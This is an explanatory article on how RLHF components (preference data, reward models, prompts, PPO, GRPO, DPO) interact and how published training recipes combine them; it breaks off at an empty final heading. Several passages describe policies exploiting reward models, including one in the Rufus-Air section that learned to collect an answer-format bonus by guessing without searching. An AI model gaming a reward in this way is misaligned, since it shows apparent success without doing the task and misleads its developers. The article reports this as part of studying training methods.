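# How the components of reinforcement learning from human feedback interact

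## The four components and how they connect

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person, or a second model used in place of one, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can recognise one. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large collection, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

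RLHF began outside language modelling. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats Christiano and colleagues (2017) as the primary reference. They trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between short clips of play. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to summarising text. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established the three-stage recipe of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. RLHF is now one of several stages in post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A newer stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

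*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides an RLHF recipe into four components. Preference data are prompts, each with two or more answers and a judgement of which answer is better. The reward model is trained on those judgements to give any answer a score. Training prompts are unlabelled prompts that the language model answers while it trains. The learning algorithm uses scores or judgements to change the language model's parameters. The language model being trained is called the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for any rule for choosing actions.

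### One prompt through the pipeline

Lambert illustrates the effect of RLHF with a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The SFT model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It samples each token from a probability distribution, so two attempts at the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose one answer briskly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other acknowledges the stress before suggesting a single rehearsal. A labeller prefers the warmer answer. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form one record of preference data.

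A developer collects thousands of such records and trains the reward model on them. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, then receives a prompt. This stage needs no labels, so the prompt can be the presentation prompt again or one that no labeller has seen, such as a request for help before a job interview. The policy samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The cycle repeats with new prompts and the updated policy. This is online training because the policy keeps sampling new answers.

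The reward model scores the interview answer, which no person ever judges, by generalising from the labellers' judgements of the presentation answers. Much of the dependence between components comes from this generalisation. A set of training prompts is only as useful as the reward model's scores on them are accurate, and that accuracy depends on which prompts and answers the labellers saw.

Developers commonly depart from this simple process in two ways. First, they often reuse preference data in which the answers came from other language models, or in which web forum votes replaced a labeller's judgments. These answers may look little like what the policy would write, unlike on-policy data, which is sampled from the current policy or one close to it. Second, they skip the reward model and train the policy on a fixed set of preference records. This is called offline training, and its best-known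 algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO).

### The Bradley-Terry loss

A labeller's verdict is a choice between two texts, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number for one text. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, supplies the link. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has an underlying score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

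$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded judgements become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

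where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the preference data.

Suppose the reward model scores the warm answer 1.5 and the brisk one 0.5. The gap is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks the warm answer is 73%. The loss on this record is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the two scores were reversed, the predicted chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, which is what a reward model with no information would get.

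Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with one extra linear layer, which takes the network's internal state at the last token and outputs a single number. Most developers train it on the preference data only once, because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

Only differences between scores enter the loss, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to the presentation prompt leaves it unchanged. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) state formally in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that preference data identify the reward only up to a shift that can differ from prompt to prompt. Scores of 1.5 on one prompt and 0.8 on another are therefore not firm grounds for calling the first answer better. The score gap is also the same whether a probability of 0.73 comes from one labeller who wavers or a population that splits 73 to 27, so a single reward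 model records disagreement between people as if it were a weak preference.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, the policy $\pi$ trains towards this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers to prompts from the training set $D$. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over the policy's answers, of each answer's log-ratio, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

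Suppose the warm answer scores 1.5 and the policy has become about twenty times as likely to write it as the reference model was, a log-ratio of about 3. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 1.2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty is 1.5 and the net reward is zero.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since a policy that only maximised reward could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Without the penalty, continued training may raise the score while real quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Ivison and colleagues found that the value of $\beta$ mattered enough to need tuning.

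Three of the components appear in this expression. The training prompts are $D$, the reward model is $r$, and the preference data enters through $r$, which was trained on it. The fourth, the learning algorithm, searches for the maximum. The answers $y$ come from the policy $\pi$. The reward model was fitted to a fixed collection of answers, so as $\pi$ changes during training, the reward model has to score answers that are less and less like that collection.

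### PPO and GRPO

Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly. A sampled text is a sequence of discrete tokens, and no smooth path leads from the reward back through the sampling step to the parameters. Policy-gradient methods get around this by working with the probability of the text. They estimate the direction of improvement as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

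where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $A$ is the advantage, a measure of how much better the answer did than expected. A positive advantage pushes the answer's probability up and a negative one pushes it down.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to alternate between two phases: sample a batch from the current policy, then take several gradient steps on that batch before sampling again. Reusing a batch saves sampling, but after a few steps the policy is no longer the one that produced the data, and unrestrained updates can be destructively large. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the new and old probability of each sampled token and maximises

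$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\big],$$

with $\epsilon$ at, say, 0.2. Take a token with advantage +1. Once its probability has risen by 20%, the second term holds the objective at 1.2 and there is nothing more to gain from this batch. If the advantage is −1 and the probability has nonetheless risen by half, the minimum keeps the full value of −1.5, so the gradient still pulls the probability back down. The clipping removes the incentive to overshoot and leaves the incentive to correct a mistake.

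Schulman and colleagues tested ways of limiting step size on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best variant with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and a version with neither averaged −0.39. The tasks involved moving robots and no text, so the results are stronger evidence for having some limit on step size than for using any particular limit with a language model.

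The clip and the KL penalty in the RLHF objective are easy to confuse. The clip compares the policy with a version from a few steps earlier, which is replaced with every batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the SFT model and so measures the change accumulated over the whole run. A policy can therefore stay within the clip range at every step and still end up far from the SFT model.

PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to compute advantages. At each token, the value model predicts the reward still to come, and the advantage is how much better or worse the outcome is than that prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the policy. Its task is difficult because it must make a prediction at every token, while the reward model normally scores only the complete answer.

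Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers, the reward model scores all of them, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four answers with scores 1, 2, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. The clipped objective comes from PPO. The KL penalty goes directly into the loss, whereas the standard PPO set-up subtracts it from the reward at each token.

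Comparison within a group suits a Bradley-Terry reward model well, because subtracting the group's mean score removes any arbitrary shift in the scores for a prompt. However, GRPO learns only from prompts on which the answers differ in score. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that, for problems with a right answer, if all the samples succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient apart from the KL term. A reward model with continuous scores seldom produces exact ties, but when all the answers are about equally good, dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges differences that may be noise. *OR Else* (2026) notes that how informative a group is depends on its size, the diversity of its rewards, and even the convention for computing the standard deviation.

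*OR Else* also treats GRPO's advantage estimate and its clipped loss as separate design choices, and replaces the loss but keeps the estimate. The "learning algorithm" therefore has several parts, and two GRPO experiments may differ in parts not named in their titles.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and removes the reinforcement learning. The argument of Rafailov and colleagues has four steps.

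The best policy for any given reward has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the objective can be rearranged into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$, where

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum lies at $\pi = \pi_r$. This best policy is the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and the results rescaled to sum to one. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1.0 multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000.

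Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But it can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. When we substitute this expression into the model, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which contains the intractable sum, cancels because it is the same for both answers.

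What remains is the probability of the labeller's choice in terms of the policy alone. Replacing the ideal policy with the one under training, and minimising the negative log-probability of the recorded choices as for a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

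The policy now also serves as a reward model, and its implicit reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the answer's log-ratio. Researchers have since proposed many variants of this loss.

In the presentation example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the warm answer might have a log-ratio of +2 partway through training, which makes it about seven times as likely as under the reference model. The brisk answer might have a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about one twentieth as likely. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when both log-ratios were zero. The gradient pushes the likelihood of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a weight of $\sigma(-0.5)$, or about 0.38. This weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the largest weights.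 Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one would give the same margin and the same loss, but both answers would be less likely than before training. Because probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must have gone to answers outside the pair, which offline DPO never samples or scores. PPO and GRPO sample from the model during training, so the reward model can penalise those answers if they are sampled.

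The derivation showing that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF is exact if labellers behave as the Bradley-Terry model describes, but it concerns the ideal solution. Training on a limited set of pairs may not reach that solution, particularly when the answers come from a model other than the reference model. The original procedure samples both answers from the reference model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fitting a substitute to the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch.

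### What each method needs

The table sets the three algorithms side by side in their standard forms.

| | Offline DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Train the policy directly | Train the reward model | Train the reward model |
| Separate reward model | None; implicit in the policy | Required | Required |
| Training prompts | Only those in the preference pairs | A set of their own, without labels | A set of their own, without labels |
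| Answers used to update the policy | Fixed before training | New samples from the policy | Groups of new samples from the policy |
| Source of the advantage | None needed | Trained value model | Group mean and standard deviation |
| KL penalty | Built into the loss through the log-ratios | Usually subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |

These differences affect the computing resources each method needs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts three models in PPO (the policy, reference and value models), and RLHF adds a reward model. GRPO needs no value model but must generate many answers per prompt. DPO needs only the policy and reference models, and it avoids generating text during training, which Ivison and colleagues describe as usually the slow part.

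These methods differ in how easily a developer can add new prompts. In offline DPO, prompts come with preference pairs, so a developer who wants to train the policy on new prompts must first obtain answers and judgements for them. With PPO or GRPO, the developer can add prompts without this step, though many still take the prompts for policy training from the reward model's data.

Later components can also feed back into earlier ones. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO in which the policy's latest answers become new training data for the reward model, mixed with 10% of older data. In the online form of RLHF that Chi and colleagues describe, the current policy answers a new prompt twice, a judge picks the better answer, and the pair joins the preference data for the next round. That version uses a DPO-style loss on newly sampled pairs, so a DPO-style loss does not by itself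 make a method offline.

### Main effects and interactions

Which component matters most is an empirical question, and the terms used to answer it come from the statistics of experimental design. An ablation changes or removes one component while holding the rest fixed, and a factorial study tries combinations of settings. A component's main effect is the average change it produces across the settings of the others. Two components interact when the change one produces depends on the setting of the other.

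Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with DPO and with PPO on several preference datasets, cut to equal size where possible. The two-by-two table compares the two methods on two of those datasets, HH-RLHF, which contains human judgements, and UltraFeedback, which contains synthetic ones. Each figure is an average over six categories of ability. The SFT model scored 56.8 before any preference training.

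| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Gain from UltraFeedback | +3.2 | +4.3 | |

Switching to UltraFeedback adds 3.2 points under DPO and 4.3 under PPO, for an average gain, or main effect, of 3.75. Switching from DPO to PPO adds 1.2 points on UltraFeedback and 0.1 on the other dataset, a main effect of 0.65. The interaction is the 1.1-point difference between these two gains from PPO, and it is larger than the main effect of the algorithm.

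Ablations that change one component at a time would have missed the interaction between data and algorithm. DPO on HH-RLHF scores 57.8. Changing only the data adds 3.2 points, and changing only the algorithm adds 0.1. Together those gains predict a score of 61.1 for the combination, but the measured score is 62.2. An experimenter with accurate results only from HH-RLHF could reasonably have concluded that the choice of algorithm was irrelevant, while one with accurate results only from UltraFeedback would have concluded that it mattered.

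Ivison and colleagues report no estimate of how much a score would vary if the same run were repeated, so an interaction of 1.1 points may be partly chance. For each PPO run, they also trained the reward model on the dataset being tested and took the training prompts from it, so the 4.3 points attributed to data reflect changes in the preference data, the reward model and the prompts together.

Full factorial studies of RLHF take a lot of compute. Four components with two settings each make sixteen combinations, before any repeats. Lambert estimates that a single ablation run in research on scaling up reinforcement learning takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Smaller models need far less compute, but their results may not carry over to larger ones.

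Some combinations of components are impossible. Offline DPO has no separate reward model to enlarge and no separate set of prompts to replace, so the effect of either change can be measured only in PPO, GRPO or a similar method. Switching from offline DPO to PPO therefore changes more than the loss. It also replaces fixed answers with newly sampled ones and puts a separate reward model between the labels and the policy. To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers have to hold these other factors constant, for instance by running DPO on pairs of answers newly sampled from the current policy and ranked by the same reward model.

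## How published training recipes combine the components

Published recipes show which combinations developers have chosen in practice. Two of the six compared here, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) and Meta's Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), are now mainly of historical interest. Both relied on paid people to compare answers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, used language models for most of this work in Tülu 3 (2024) and in OLMo 3, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Apple still used human graders for the models in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Amazon's recipe, described in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), needs no new judgements because it uses a reward model that another developer had already trained.

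| Recipe | Who judged the answers | Who wrote the answers | Algorithm | Reward model | Prompts for the policy | Rounds of preference collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Mostly OpenAI's SFT models | PPO | 6 billion parameters, trained on the contractors' rankings | Mostly requests from OpenAI's API customers | Mostly one |
| Llama 3 | Paid annotators | Meta's own recent models | SFT on the best of many samples, then DPO | Trained on all human judgements; selects SFT examples | Prompts from recent preference data, among others | Six |
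| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | A pool of models, including Tülu 3's SFT model | DPO, then PPO with checkable rewards | None scores the answers | Reused SFT prompts and new ones, then problems with checks | One |
| OLMo 3 | GPT-4.1 for about half the pairs, a fixed rule for most others | A pool of open models | DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | None in the DPO stage | Chat, instructions, code, science and other tasks | One |
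| Apple 2025 | Human graders | Not stated | RLOO, a relative of GRPO | Trained on text and image preferences | General prompts, plus maths and science problems with known answers | Not stated |
| Rufus-Air | Nobody new | Nobody new | GRPO in the RLHF stage | An open model with 8 billion parameters | 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF in the RLHF stage | None |

Each row of the table differs from the next in several columns, so the table cannot show which choice made a model good. Some choices do occur together. For example, the recipes that start with DPO need no reward model to update the policy, and the recipe with the most rounds also has the most human labelling.

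### Collecting preferences from the latest policy

OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to train on. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts and then ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts without labels. The components matched well when PPO began because the policy started as an SFT model, the contractors had mostly ranked answers from SFT models, and both sets of prompts came largely from the same customers. PPO then changed the policy while the reward model stayed fixed. OpenAI noted that a developer could repeat the process with comparisons between answers from the current best policy, but it did little of this itself.

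Meta trained Llama 3 on human preferences in six rounds. In each round, annotators compared answers from two of Meta's models and rated how strongly they preferred one. Meta trained a reward model on these judgements, sampled answers from the latest policy (typically 10 to 30 per prompt), and kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. It used these answers for SFT and then ran DPO on recent preference pairs. The improved models wrote answers for the next round. Meta chose DPO over PPO because DPO needed less compute for the largest models and did better on instruction-following tests. The reward model's scores therefore affected the policy only through the choice of SFT examples.

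Repeating the process can correct mistakes that the existing comparisons don't cover. Suppose the first round trains the policy to sympathise with worried users, such as the one who panics about a presentation. By the end of the round, the policy may open every answer with two paragraphs of sympathy. The more sympathetic answer always won in the reward model's training data, so the reward model scores two paragraphs higher than one. The existing comparisons can't correct this because no earlier model wrote such answers. If labellers now compare the policy's current answers, they will start to reject the more effusive ones. The next reward model can learn from these comparisons how much sympathy is too much, and the next policy can learn it from the reward model.

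Meta had already made this argument in its report on Llama 2 (2023), for which it collected new comparisons before each round of tuning. Older comparisons still had some value. For Llama 3, Meta trained each reward model on all the comparisons it had, but for DPO it used mainly the latest batches, whose answers were closest to what the policy would write.

Repeated rounds of training make the data, the reward model and the policy depend on one another, so the contribution of any one of them is hard to isolate. A better policy generates different response pairs, those pairs train a different reward model, and that reward model selects the examples for the next policy. To test the fourth round's preference data alone, a researcher would have to train some other policy on it, and the data would then no longer be on-policy.

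### Ai2's single pass

Repeated human labelling is slow and expensive. Ai2 ran the preference stage once and used models as judges. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tülu 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the 260,000 OLMo 3 preference pairs into 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, 125,000 based on a rule that prefers a stronger model's answer to a weaker model's, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse OLMo 3's SFT and DPO procedure, gives a total of only 150,000 pairs. The two papers may be describing different versions of the data.

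A single pass with DPO has no reward model that can go out of date, but its preference pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. Ai2 reduced this problem in Tülu 3 by including answers from the SFT model that DPO was about to train. After DPO, both recipes use a kind of reward that does not depend on preference data.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the training loop of RLHF but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the policy's final answer to a math problem with a known solution, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The learning algorithm can stay the same, and most of the recipes here use GRPO or a close variant.

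RLVR needs no preference data, but each training prompt must come with a solution or a test. A checker is accurate on the problems it covers but can't score answers to requests such as interview advice, which a reward model can score with uncertain accuracy. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, could leave out RLHF altogether for its coding model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous check, so the developers never had to train a reward model whose noise might dominate the gradient.

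A program that checks a number stays accurate however far the policy moves, which also removes one reason for the KL penalty. Chang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero for their reasoning stage and for most of their coding stage. The Chinese company Z.ai dropped the KL term from reasoning training for its open model *GLM-5* (2026) to speed up improvement. In Amazon's search stage, where a language model judged the answers, Chang and colleagues put a small penalty back. The policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty and reached 0.94 with it. The score on held-out questions also rose with the penalty.

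A policy can still exploit a checkable reward if the developer checks the wrong thing. The search stage at first included a bonus for putting a final answer in the required box. The policy learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching, so Chang and colleagues removed it.

### Before, alongside or after

Most current recipes use both kinds of reward, but developers disagree about the order. Two NVIDIA reports, *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), describe different orders for successive versions of the same model. In the table, "agentic" training means training on tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps.

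| Recipe | Order of training | Preference training relative to checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Before |
| Apple 2025 | SFT, then one stage with both rewards | Alongside |
| GLM-5 | SFT, reasoning, agentic tasks, general quality, distillation | After |
| Nemotron 3 Super | SFT, RLVR, software engineering, RLHF | After |
| Rufus-Air | SFT, six stages with mostly checkable rewards, RLHF | After |
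| Nemotron 3.5 Super | SFT, RLVR and RLHF together, specialist teachers, distillation | Alongside, then again in a specialist |

Ai2 has the most direct evidence for putting preference training first. It ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 from two starting points, the SFT model and the same model after DPO. Starting from the DPO model gave the best overall results on a subset of Ai2's tests. Ai2 had filtered the training problems separately for each starting model, which could have explained the difference, so it also trained the SFT model on the problems chosen for the DPO model. *Olmo 3* reports that the SFT model performed about the same with either set of problems. The comparison supports having a DPO stage before RLVR, but it does not test the same preference training after RLVR, which is the order Amazon and NVIDIA's April recipe would suggest.

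### Apple's mixed stage

Apple trains on rewards from a reward model and from rules in one stage. It first fits the reward model to preferences about text and images. The reward model then scores the policy's answers to general text prompts and to prompts with images, while rules check its answers to mathematics problems and to science problems with images. Each update can draw on both rewards, so if training on preferences starts to damage mathematical ability, training on the mathematics problems counteracts the damage within the same stage.

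Apple's algorithm is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each answer with the average of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Under RLOO, four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1.33, 0, 0 and +1.33, close to the values that GRPO gives them. Multiplying the reward model's scores by ten would multiply the RLOO advantages by ten but leave the GRPO advantages unchanged. A mathematics problem with one correct answer out of four gives that answer an RLOO advantage of 1. In a mixed stage, the scale of the reward model's scores therefore affects how much preferences influence training relative to mathematics. Apple does not say how it balanced preferences and mathematics.

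GRPO's division by the standard deviation puts rewards on a common scale, but it can also amplify noise. Chang and colleagues quantify this effect for their search stage, where a language model gives partial credit and does not always give the same answer the same grade. If one of 16 answers to a question scores higher than the other 15, which are tied, its advantage is +3.75 whether it leads by a full point or by a tenth. They also ran two versions that differed only in this division. At matched points in training, the version without it scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the version with it. This is only one pair of runs on one task, but it suggests that the best form of the algorithm depends on how reliable the reward is.

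Apple's evidence concerns the mixed stage as a whole and doesn't compare it with separate stages. In human evaluations of multilingual performance, the model after RLHF won 16 comparisons for every 9 it lost to the SFT model. Apple also found that human graders disagreed on 20–30% of a sample of its preference data, usually where the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. It used a second reward model to help choose better prompts.

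### The reasoning behind Rufus-Air's order

Rufus-Air's training has eight stages, each starting from the model that the previous one produced. The first is SFT on about nine million public examples. The next six are reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding with tools, and web search. The last is RLHF.

Chang and colleagues give two reasons for this sequence. The stages move from basic to advanced skills, so that each can build on earlier ones, and roughly from reliable to exploitable rewards. A learned reward model for open-ended answers is the easiest to exploit, because the policy can find features that raise the score without making the answer better, so they put it last to limit how long the policy trains against it. The instruction-following stage seems to break this order, since a language model judges some of its answers but it runs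 before stages with strict tests. They say the policy already followed instructions fairly well, which left it little room to exploit the judge, and they saw no serious exploitation at that stage.

This argument is stronger against mixing the rewards than against running RLHF as a separate, earlier stage. A 29-update RLHF stage trains the policy against the reward model for 29 updates wherever it comes in the sequence. Its position still matters, because later stages might preserve or correct bad habits the policy learned during an early RLHF stage. They might also undo the improvement in style that RLHF was meant to provide.

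For the RLHF stage, Amazon used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and prompts from HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Amazon did not label any answers for this stage. Chang and colleagues chose the prompts after trials with other sets, and discarded the human labels that came with them. They preferred online training to DPO so that the reward would act on the policy's own answers. They also lowered the positive scores of overlong answers, because answers had been growing longer without becoming more useful.

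As intended, the stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares answers to open-ended prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The judge was a different model from the reward model, so the gain was not just a higher score from the model used in training. Scores on the run's own checks of mathematics and instruction following moved by at most 1.3 points. On creative writing, the final model still trailed the version made by Z.ai, the base model's original developer, which scored 60.3%.

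Later training stages can undo the gains from earlier ones, since every stage changes the same parameters. The coding-agent stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 65.6% to 67.8%, but after two more stages the finished model scored 65.6% again. Nobody measured the score between those two stages. Some smaller changes in scores may be noise, since two measurements of the same intermediate model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave 71.1% and 73.4%.

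Chang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the recipe rests on experience rather than full ablations. They chose the order of the training stages based on earlier experiments and their compute budget, and they say that it worked, not that it is the best order. They did test one step, and found that instruction-following training produced larger gains when it started from the reasoning-trained model than when it started from the SFT model.

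### NVIDIA's case for training together

Earlier Nemotron models learned different tasks in separate stages, but NVIDIA trained the Nemotron 3 family on many tasks at once. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) says that joint training is more stable, less prone to exploitation of the reward and better overall, and that staged training often weakened some abilities. As evidence, it cites scores that rose steadily while the smallest model, Nano, trained on all the tasks together. This is encouraging for joint training, but steady gains in one joint run cannot show that a staged run would have done worse.

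The claim also conflicts less with Amazon's practice than it first appears to, because NVIDIA was disputing the division of reasoning, coding and similar tasks into separate stages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists RLHF separately from the joint stage, and *Nemotron 3 Super* still had a distinct RLHF stage after RLVR and software engineering. NVIDIA did not run RLVR and RLHF together until Nemotron 3.5 Super, for which it sent each answer to a checker or a reward model depending on the task. Even then, it went on to train a separate specialist on preferences.

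### Specialists and distillation

That specialist, which NVIDIA calls the alignment teacher, is one of several copies of the model that NVIDIA trained further on particular abilities. Its rewards come from a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer before grading it. The reward model compares each answer from the policy with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B and grades it on several criteria, and NVIDIA averages the grades. In earlier versions, it compared the policy's answers with one another. Using a fixed answer means that all the policy's answers to a prompt are compared with the same thing, although the comparison may become less informative once the policy's answers are almost always better. This teacher's training data include newly collected preferences.

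NVIDIA combines the specialists through on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and the teacher for that type of prompt gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ the student and $c_t$ the text so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is about +1.1 and the student's probability rises. With the numbers reversed, it is −1.1. Every token gets its own signal, and this step needs no reward model or checker.

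In this part of training, preference data and the reward model now affect the final model only indirectly, and the developer also has to choose what share of the prompts goes to each teacher. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the alignment teacher receives 20% of the prompts in the first phase of distillation and 30% in the second. NVIDIA split the process because some abilities peaked after a few steps and then declined, while chat quality and vision improved more slowly. In the second phase, it stopped using the teachers for reasoning and agentic tasks and used those prompts to keep the student close to its earlier state.

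Z.ai's GLM-5 recipe also uses distillation, training for general quality after reasoning and agentic tasks and then distilling from the final models of earlier stages to recover lost abilities. The reward for general quality combines three sources. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that output a score are consistent and need little compute, but are easier to exploit. Generative reward models are harder to exploit but vary more from one grading to the next. *GLM-5* presents the blend as a way to offset the weaknesses of each. Z.ai also added answers by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tended to make answers verbose and formulaic.

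The results for Nemotron 3.5 Super show how hard it is to evaluate the preference training in such a pipeline. Compared with the older, much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model looks much better or about the same depending on the judge. On NVIDIA's internal chat test, which a language model scores, it won 52.7% of comparisons, against 34.3% for Ultra. In Text Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, its preliminary rating was 1420 and Ultra's was 1426 after a correction for style, a difference well within the margin of error. The two models differ in far more than their preference training, so neither comparison isolates its effect.

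### What closed developers leave out

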